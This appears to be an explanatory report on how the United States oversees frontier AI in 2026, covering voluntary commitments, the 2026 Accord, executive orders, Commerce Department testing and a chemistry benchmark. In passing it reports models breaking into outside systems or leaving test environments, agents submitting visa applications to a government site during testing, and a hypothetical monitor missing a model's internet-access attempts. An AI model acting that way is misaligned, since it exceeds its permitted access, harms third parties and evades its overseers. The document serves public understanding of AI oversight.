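# How the United States oversees frontier AI: voluntary commitments, negotiated orders and law

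## Who oversees frontier AI in the United States, and with what powers

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. No general federal statute governs these models or their developers, and no act of Congress requires a developer to test a frontier model before release, meet a safety standard, or tell a federal agency when a model escapes its controls. Oversight instead comes from the companies' public promises, testing agreements with the Commerce Department, officials' demands on individual companies, and the laws of a few states. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) describes a federal approach that relies largely on voluntary benchmarks and evaluations, partnerships with industry, and the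 powers agencies already hold.

That description still held in early December. Lawmakers were circulating several bills and discussion drafts but had no clear consensus on which core ideas could become law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) counted three serious frontier bills. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and no statute yet does either. Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027 while Donald Trump keeps the presidency, and lawyers at Crowell & Moring think divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). The AI measure with the best chance of passing before January is probably a limit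 on chip exports, which members of both parties are pushing to attach to the annual defense bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

Many federal laws, including export controls, consumer protection law, and the statutes on fraud and computer crime, apply to AI companies without mentioning frontier models. Much of current oversight consists of officials using these older powers, or hinting that they might.

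### Voluntary commitments, negotiated orders and fixed rules

Three questions sort the demands on frontier developers: who can change the requirement, whom it binds, and what follows a breach.

| | Who can change it | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company that made it | No one in law | Bad publicity, official displeasure, perhaps a deception case |
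| Negotiated order | Officials and the company, by more bargaining | One company | Whatever other powers officials choose to use |
| Fixed rule | A legislature or agency, by a known procedure | Everyone in a defined class | A penalty set out in the rule |

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company makes publicly or to the government without being legally required to. The current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of pledges on internal controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed at a December 3 meeting with officials to hire external auditors by the end of the month. That commitment remains voluntary because no law penalizes a company that misses the deadline. Such promises can still acquire some legal weight. *What's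 In A Name?* (2026), by lawyers at Arnold & Porter, points out that they can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that never signed.

A negotiated order is a binding or half-binding demand on one company, whose terms the company negotiates with officials. There were two in June 2026. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) reports that on June 12 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organizations that the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default, but thought cooperation was the best way to wider access. Axios's *AI+ Government*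 called this pattern of case-by-case interventions without clear rules a "shadow AI policy".

It is hard to say what would have followed a refusal, as is typical of a negotiated order. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, gave a hint when he vowed in an interview to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not cooperate with the government (The Information, *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*).

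Despite the similar name, a negotiated order has little in common with negotiated rulemaking, a formal procedure in US administrative law. A negotiated order comes out of private talks and applies to the company that took part in them. In negotiated rulemaking, an agency convenes a committee of affected interests, announces it publicly, and tries to reach consensus on the text of a proposed regulation. The agency then puts that text out for public comment. The resulting rule applies to a whole class of regulated parties, and outsiders can read and challenge it.

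A fixed rule is a published requirement that applies to everyone in a defined class, with a stated penalty and a stated process for changing it. The Commerce Department's export regulations are fixed rules, and so are the state statutes on frontier models. Most of the fixed rules about the models themselves come from those statutes.

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 offers developers a "voluntary" framework for giving the government early access to their models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the technology-friendly right, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left, both argue that the framework is licensing in practice. Officials finalized it in August but had not published it by the time of CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).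 Even if the two papers are right about the pressure on developers, a requirement that the public cannot read does not meet the definition of a fixed rule.

### The actors and their legal powers

The White House directs the federal agencies, issues executive orders and can veto bills, but it cannot pass laws. Since October 2026 it has coordinated AI policy through the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by four officials: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its leaders warned AI companies in October that they would not tolerate delayed notification of incidents. But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first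 official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Any power they have to enforce the warning comes from their other offices.

The Commerce Department has both the weakest and the strongest federal tools for overseeing frontier AI. Its AI testing center, CAISI, was formerly the AI Safety Institute. It tests models under agreements with developers and cannot compel any developer to take part. Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not cover every frontier developer, and the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

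The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, can compel companies to comply. Those controls rest on statutes, regulations and, for much of their history, emergency powers, and violations carry civil and criminal penalties, as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* explains. In November 2026 the department added Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company accused of helping move restricted chips to China, to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the firms named there. The published regulations also leave officials wide discretion to grant licenses. Licensing records described by Lau and colleagues show that, as of May 2026, officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers.

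Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives roles to two security agencies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, decides which models pass a classified threshold of cyber capability and so count as "covered frontier models". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, advises on that decision and issues Binding Operational Directives. These directives bind civilian federal agencies, not developers, but they can affect developers that sell to the government because, according to lawyers at Linklaters (2026), they routinely become part of contract standards for vendors.

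The Pentagon, which the administration also calls the Department of War, has leverage as a very large customer because it chooses which models to buy and on what terms. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, the president told the national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable, steerable and controllable. Michael has also taken on building the system through which developers are to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards).

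The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate companies and sue over unfair or deceptive practices. It has no special mandate over frontier models, but it may have a deception case against a company that breaks a public safety promise. This is one of the few ways that breaking a voluntary commitment can lead to a legal penalty. The Justice Department prosecutes computer crime and fraud, whether or not AI is involved. In November 2026 it announced a task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, which lawyers discuss in the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*.

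Only Congress can write the missing statute, and it can also withhold money and subpoena executives. From January the Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. With every member voting, overriding a Trump veto would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators, as well as every Democrat.

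States can legislate on frontier models unless federal law displaces, or preempts, their laws. Several require transparency plans and incident reports, and Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In December 2025, Trump signed an order that sought a single national approach, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). But an executive order cannot by itself preempt a state statute. That takes an act of Congress or a federal rule based on one.

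The developers have no public authority, but they control the models, the computers that run them and most of the knowledge of how the models behave. They write their own safety frameworks, which are company policies on which dangerous capabilities to test for and what to do if they find them. They can decline to join a voluntary scheme or challenge a compulsory one in court, though a company that hopes to sell to the government or release its next model on time may be reluctant to do either.

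Advocates have no formal powers, so they try to influence those who do. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants Congress to require audits of every frontier developer. A newer group, Irreplaceable, has begun a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development. The public is receptive, with 64% of Americans in a September poll cited by AP saying AI was developing too fast. Private plaintiffs can act more directly, through the courts. Some have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow, or "pace", AI development, so cooperating on safety carries legal risk.

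### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, usually to the agencies under him. *Executive Orders*, by the Congressional Research Service, explains that an order can have the force of law if the president issues it under a power granted to him by the Constitution or a statute. Such an order can put duties on private companies. Otherwise, the president can only tell his officials how to use the authority they already have. Trump did only that in Order 14434 of September 2026, which told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". It changed no statute and put no obligation on anyone outside the government.

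Courts can strike down an executive order that exceeds the president's powers, as the Supreme Court did in the 1952 *Youngstown* case after Harry Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills. According to the National Constitution Center's *Defining the President’s Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders*, Congress can pass a law to override an order that rests on powers it delegated. It cannot directly undo an order that rests on powers the Constitution gives the president alone, though it can try to deny funding to the resulting programs.

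Executive orders most often end when a new president revokes them. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* traces one policy through several such reversals. George W. Bush revoked Bill Clinton's order in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked Bush's in January 2009.

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Its requirements for private developers relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president steer industry, and gather information from it, for national defense. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report to the government on their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and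 the results of safety tests. The order did not require them to get the government's permission before releasing a model.

Whether the 1950 act gave Biden this authority was disputed. Researchers at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented institute at George Mason University, argued that the act has a confined scope, that earlier presidents had used it for tangible supply-chain and production crises, and that Biden lacked the authority for specific parts of his order. Trump made the question moot by revoking the whole order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after the order was issued. Order 14110 had come close to a fixed rule, since it published a duty, defined the class it covered and relied on a statute.

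Trump's Order 14409 invokes no statute, and a clause in it says it should not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have imposed licensing by executive order anyway, and that courts would have blocked the attempt. Linklaters warns developers not to rely on the clause, since a president can easily revise or repeal an order. Even without the clause, though, Trump would need a statute to require licenses.

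### Timeline, July 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | The Biden White House brokers voluntary safety commitments with AI companies | Crowell & Moring |
| October 30, 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Federal Register |
| January 20, 2025 | Trump revokes Order 14110 | Congressional Research Service |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs Order 14365 on a national AI policy framework | Federal Register |
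| March 2026 | The White House sends Congress a legislative framework for AI | AP |
| June 2, 2026 | Trump signs Order 14409 on early government access to new models | Federal Register |
| June 12, 2026 | The administration forces Anthropic to withdraw two models | Lee |
| June 26, 2026 | OpenAI confirms a limited first release of GPT-5.6 | RANE |
| August 2026 | Officials finalize the voluntary testing framework without publishing it | CBS News |
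| September 29, 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Crowell & Moring |
| October 4, 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Crowell & Moring |
| November 3, 2026 | Democrats win majorities in the House and Senate | Lau and colleagues |
| December 3, 2026 | Accord signatories agree dates for auditors and board reviews | CNA |

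## Public pledges by AI companies, from 2023 to the 2026 Accord

Presidents Biden and Trump obtained safety promises from AI companies in much the same way. Officials and companies agreed on a short text, executives came to the White House to endorse it, and the government published it. In 2023 several companies also repeated the promises on their own websites. Signing is voluntary, so such a text contains only what every signatory will accept.

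### What gives a pledge force

A public promise gives customers, journalists and employees something to hold a company to. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the purpose of the 2026 Accord was to give the public and customers confidence that the technology works as intended (The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026)). But breaking a promise hurts a company's reputation only if outsiders find out, and much safety work happens where they cannot see it.

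Officials can also cite a pledge to the company that made it. Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, has stressed that the government must make sure the Accord's commitments turn into action, MeriTalk (2026) reports. He cannot fine a company for breaking the Accord, but he works alongside Emil Michael of the Pentagon, who has threatened uncooperative companies with export controls. Signatories therefore have reasons to keep the Force satisfied.

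A deception case over a broken pledge would rest on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, and the states have nearly identical laws. The FTC would argue that the company had misled consumers about what it does, not that it had let down the White House. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), an analysis from the law firm Kelley Drye, gives precedents. The FTC brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programs for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. It has also challenged false claims about following the advertising industry's codes. In each case the commission considers the overall impression a statement leaves on a reasonable consumer, so careful drafting does not always protect the company.

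It is unclear how far this theory would apply to frontier safety. The FTC needs a statement definite enough to be false, but the companies' 2023 pledges are full of words like "developing" and "prioritizing". The FTC must also show that the claim mattered to consumers, which is probably easier for a promise about their personal data than for one about how a company monitors a model in training. Most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so there are fewer court rulings to rely on.

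The commission also has to be willing to bring the case. In 2026 it proposed a policy statement under which an AI company's omissions, as well as its false statements, could count as deceiving users. The examples in Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* concern companies that alter a model's answers for ideological or political reasons, which is a different matter from breaking a safety promise. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is the official best placed to penalize a broken pledge, but he also helps lead the task force that is working out the Accord's details with the companies.

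### The White House commitments of 2023

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) sets out in detail. The companies would:

1. have their own staff and outsiders "red-team" their models, meaning attack them to find weaknesses, in areas that include misuse, biology and cybersecurity;
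2. share information on dangerous capabilities and on attempts to get around safeguards, and create a mechanism for developing common standards;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models, limit access to staff who need it, and run a program to detect insider threats;
4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for example by paying bounties;
5. develop watermarks or other ways for people to recognize AI-generated audio and images;
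6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limitations, suitable uses and safety tests;
7. prioritize research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

Eight more companies joined on September 12, 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

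The promises vary in how much they demand. A reader can check whether a company published a report on a new model, but would find it much harder to say what counts as failing to prioritize research on societal risks. In its analysis, Kelley Drye identifies the testing and reporting promises as ones the FTC could act on immediately, and mentions the criticism that some of the others described things the companies were already doing. It also points out that the companies apparently promised nothing about the data they train on.

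Where the promises mention particular models, they cover only generative models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of July 2023, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. That limit exempted every product then on sale, but it exempts no new frontier model today. The companies also agreed that the promises would last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. No such federal regulation exists, so on a plain reading the promises still apply, although a company might argue that newer state laws have replaced them. Researchers have since scored the companies on how well they kept these promises.

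### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul that South Korea and Britain hosted, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati firms, as well as five of the six companies that later signed the Accord. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds, the levels of severe risk that the company would consider intolerable.

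The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Neither White House text contains such a promise. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed one.

### The text of the 2026 Accord

Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Some later reports, including CNA's on the December meeting, name SpaceX instead of xAI, but the signatory is the same.

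More executives attended the meeting than signed the accord. Those present included Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two Palantir executives, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon were among the first seven companies to sign the 2023 voluntary commitments, and Palantir joined that September.

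The Accord fills a single page, plus a page of signatures. It opens with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. The signatories then agree to four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- Each company will put in place "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
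- An internal team will check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" will assess whether the same controls, monitoring and detection work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors will oversee this work, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

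The wording on hacking came after Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed tests in which their models got into outside systems or went beyond the test environment.

The companies will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns of their own.

On legislation, the signatories agree only that "over time" it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which leaves each of them free to oppose any particular bill. They make a firmer promise at the end, committing themselves to the controls and audits whether or not any law requires them. A regulator looking for a definite public claim to enforce would probably start with that promise.

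The Accord sets no deadlines or penalties, and it doesn't require companies to publish audit results or report incidents to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies a single testing method. The text describes what every company "training and deploying" frontier models should do, and many businesses deploy models that others trained, but only the six signatories have promised anything.

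Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Zuckerberg presented the text as a start that the whole industry could agree on, not the only thing the companies would ever do. Its brevity fits his account, because the six companies disagree about how dangerous the technology is and a longer text would have given them more to disagree about.

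### The Super Intelligence Force

On the day of the signing, Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety. Five days later, on October 4, he announced the Super Intelligence Force. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and its stated purpose is to coordinate federal efforts so that the United States keeps its lead in AI and Americans benefit (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)).

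Much of what the public knows about the Force's charter comes from press reports. According to Hindustan Times, Clayton is the chair, and Ferguson, Michael and Kupor are vice chairs. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members. The charter also lists David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as outside participants.

The Force has 120 days to write a report for the president, so it is due around February 1, 2027, counting from the announcement. The report is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Members will also look at particular sectors, including finance, energy, transportation, agriculture and the water supply. Trump told them to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical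 infrastructure and the AI companies.

Incident reporting may be the most important item in the charter for the Accord, because the signatories did not promise to tell the government when something goes wrong. The charter proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their safeguards. In a television interview on October 17, Clayton called incident reporting a central priority. To explain why the Force was considering a mandatory system, he cited a recent case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. He said officials had immediately told the company to help the affected organizations patch their systems.

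Clayton said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." He wants to apply that principle, but the Force has no power to make it a rule. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, told CNN that the initiative lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations.

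### The dates set on December 3

Members of the Force met the six signatories on December 3, 2026, and the White House published a statement about what the companies had agreed to do. The verbs in that statement differ from item to item:

| What the companies will do | By when | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Form the internal team | December 31, 2026 | "agreed" |
| Hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 | "agreed" |
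| Announce a plan for the technical controls | December 31, 2026 | "agreed" |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | January 31, 2027 | "committed" |
| Have the independent board committee meet to review compliance | January 31, 2027 | "will aim" |

Four of the five items are worded as firm commitments, though none is enforceable. The fifth is the board meeting, which the companies only aim to hold. In September they had promised without qualification to designate a board committee, and that promise stands. A company could therefore name its committee and miss the January date for the meeting without breaking its word.

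On technical controls, the companies agreed only to announce a plan by December 31. In the White House statement, as quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), they agreed to announce "a roadmap and timeline for implementing" the controls. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but CNA's report also describes an announcement about how the companies will implement the controls. Nobody has published a date by which the controls themselves must work.

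The order of the deadlines is also a little odd, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the controls that the auditors will assess. This could help if the auditors show what the standards should cover. But an auditor that helps to write a standard and then checks the company against it is partly reviewing its own work.

### The 2023 and 2026 promises compared

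The companies promised quite different things in the two White House texts. The table lists the eight promises of 2023 in order, then what was new in 2026.

| Subject | July 2023 commitments | September 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming of models | Monitoring during training and deployment; an outside assessment of the controls |
| Sharing and standards | Share information on risks; create a mechanism for common standards | Meet regularly to establish standards and best practices |
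| Model weights | Protect unreleased weights and detect insider threats | No specific promise |
| Flaws found by outsiders | Encourage reports, for example through bounties | No specific promise |
| AI-generated media | Develop watermarks or other labels | No promise |
| Public reporting | Publish capabilities, limitations and test results | No promise; auditors report to the board committee |
| Societal risks | Prioritize research on bias, discrimination and privacy | No promise |
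| Beneficial uses | Build systems for problems such as climate change | No promise |
| Unauthorized access by models | No specific promise | Ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways |
| Internal checking | No dedicated team for checking safety controls | A team that checks the controls and sees that the company fixes problems |
| Board oversight | No promise | An independent committee that receives reports and ensures repairs |

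In 2023 the companies mostly promised to test their models and tell people what they found. In 2026 they promised to build a system of internal control like the one a bank or a listed company has for its accounts. Unlike the 2023 text, the Accord gives named people inside the company a duty to fix problems, but it commits the companies to publish less. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia have signed both texts, so if the 2023 commitments still apply, both sets of promises apply to these five. xAI joined neither round in 2023, and with the Accord it still has no White House commitment to publish anything about its models.

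### A test case: the auditor finds a failing control

Suppose a developer's software is meant to raise an alarm whenever a model in training tries to reach the open internet. An outside auditor finds that the software misses many of these attempts. A week later, the company releases the model without fixing the software.

Under the Accord, the auditor reports the failure to the board committee, which must ensure that the company fixes it. The internal team has a similar duty. But the signatories set no deadline for repairs and did not promise to hold back a model in the meantime. The company could release the model in January, repair the software in April, and claim to have kept its promises about oversight. If it never made the repair, it would have broken the Accord, but only its staff, its directors and the auditor it pays would be sure to know. The Accord does not require any of them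 to tell the public or the government. If the model then broke into someone else's computers, the company would also have broken its promise about hacking, and the victim might notice the intrusion.

The companies did not promise in 2023 to hire auditors, and their commitments contain no specific duty to repair a weakness that outside red-teamers find. Suppose red-teamers find one in the alarm software around a new model. The company has to publish a report on the model that includes its safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing, although it can withhold details about dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. Customers might learn of the weakness when the model comes out, or they might not, because the company could argue that the report covers only the model and not the alarm software. In its introduction to the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring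 Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes a duty to make sure that products are safe before introducing them, but none of the eight promises prohibits a company from releasing an unsafe product.

The Accord requires a repair at some point and the 2023 commitments require some disclosure, but both allow the company to release the model. Only the Seoul commitments could prevent the release, and only if the failure left the model's risk above the company's own threshold and the company had no other way to reduce that risk.

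The FTC's interest would depend largely on what the company said in public. If the company advertised that independent auditors verify its safeguards, but left out that the auditors had found one safeguard failing, the FTC could argue that the overall impression was false. A company that kept quiet about its audits would be harder to pursue, because the FTC would have to build its case on the Accord itself and show that a one-page document about corporate controls was likely to affect customers' decisions.

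### Who counts as an independent auditor

This test case assumes a competent auditor who is willing to report bad news, but the Accord does not guarantee one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the signatories never defined who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by paying for a thorough examination, but also by hiring a firm that helped design its controls, agreeing on a narrow scope and receiving a favorable report.

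Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts, independent reviews of audit quality and, where appropriate, accreditation. These rules would bring business to firms like hers and could shut out competitors without accreditation. That is a reason for caution about her remedies, especially accreditation, because the people who best understand how frontier models fail may work at research groups that have never sought it. Desai accepts that these audits need technical evaluators as well as assurance professionals. But anyone can check her description of the gap against the Accord, which uses the word "independent" without defining it.

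The closest the administration has come to replying is Clayton's general argument for working with the companies. He said in October that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat", and that candid talks with the companies would keep officials informed without holding back development. He expects these talks to produce methods of governance, and has pointed to the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Federal Reserve. On that view, the Accord did not need to define an auditor in September because the companies and the Force could work out the details later.

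The minimum standards due in January cover the companies' internal controls, but the published milestones include no standard for the auditors the companies are supposed to have hired by that month. California has gone further, with new laws that create a process for validating AI auditors.

Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organization to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body could set one definition of an independent auditor for all six companies. Clayton knows the model well because he chaired the SEC, which supervises the securities industry's self-regulatory organizations. Those organizations operate under a federal statute, and the SEC can reject their rules and discipline them. An AI equivalent would have no comparable supervisor unless Congress created one.

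## Government testing by agreement: the Commerce Department's AI center

The auditors that the Accord calls for will work for the companies they examine. CAISI's evaluators work for the government, but they see an unreleased model only if its developer chooses to share it.

The Biden administration set up the center inside NIST in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The center still mainly tested whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

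### What a testing agreement provides

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from May 2026, outlines how the arrangement works:

1. The developer gives CAISI access to a model before releasing it to the public.
2. The developer often supplies a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. The public version may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, which tells evaluators that the refusal works but not what the model knows. Without the safeguards, they can measure what a user could get from a successful jailbreak.
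3. Evaluators from other agencies may join the tests. They give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from across government that CAISI convenes.
4. Evaluators can run tests in classified settings. This probably matters most for weapons, where the questions or the correct answers may be secret.
5. CAISI shares information with the developer, which decides whether to change the model. NIST's term for such changes is "voluntary product improvements".
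6. CAISI can assess the model again after its release and do further research with the developer.

CAISI cannot block a release, because no statute gives it a veto. If its evaluators found that a model could plan an attack on a power grid, they could warn the developer and other agencies, but the developer could still release it. Stopping the release would take officials with other powers, like those who made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. NIST's announcement also mentions no minimum testing period and no duty for developers to wait for the results.

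### Which companies have signed

The center announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. At the time, it planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The center has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, the White House strategy of July 2025. NIST did not say in its announcement which terms had changed.

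Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements on May 5, 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. According to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*, officials had grown alarmed at the hacking capabilities of Anthropic's new Mythos model. A day before the signing, news outlets reported that the administration was considering mandatory pre-release review of models. The three companies had probably been negotiating for longer than a day, but the prospect of mandatory review gave them a reason to prefer a voluntary arrangement.

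Microsoft has described its part in more detail than NIST has. It will work with government scientists to probe models for unexpected behavior and to develop shared datasets and testing workflows. It signed a similar agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute. The work with both governments will also include assessing safeguards, according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

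By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that developers had handed over before release. In announcing this total, NIST did not name the models, give the results or say whether any developer changed a product afterwards, so the total doesn't show whether the testing made any model safer.

Meta is notably absent from these agreements. Tom's Hardware wrote in May that all five major frontier developers were giving the government early access, but it counted Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI as the five and left out Meta. In late June the administration was pressing Meta to join, and *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the company as the lone holdout among major US developers. *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (Hale, 2026), published the same day, suggested that a deal was close. Neither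 NIST nor Meta appears to have announced one since. Meta signed the Accord in September, but the Accord contains no promise to allow government testing.

### What a test measures: the DualChem benchmark

CAISI no longer publishes its own reports on how AI systems perform, but a recent benchmark, or standardized test, shows the kind of result such work can produce. Scale AI, which builds testing infrastructure, developed the benchmark, DualChem, with CAISI under a research partnership announced in February 2025. The government chose chemistry as the subject. The results below are Scale's own, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports them, not findings from a CAISI evaluation.

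DualChem has 600 questions on topics that include molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier benchmarks relied on openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognize from the wording. DualChem's questions are realistic and "dual-use," meaning that a chemist might ask them for a legitimate purpose, but the answers could also help someone make something dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private because a model that has already seen a test can score well without having the skill being tested.

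Scale ran the test on roughly 30 frontier models. They generally answered about 50% of the dual-use questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Their judgments of how serious each question was often differed from the experts'. Models usually answered questions even when they recognized them as potentially dual-use. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, models did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

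The accuracy scores suggest how much chemistry a model could offer a malicious user, and the pattern of answers points to a fault in the safeguards that a developer could try to fix. The scores are weaker evidence of "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. A direct test of uplift would compare how well novices with and without a model could carry out the procedure in a laboratory. Scale's published figures instead compare models with experts.

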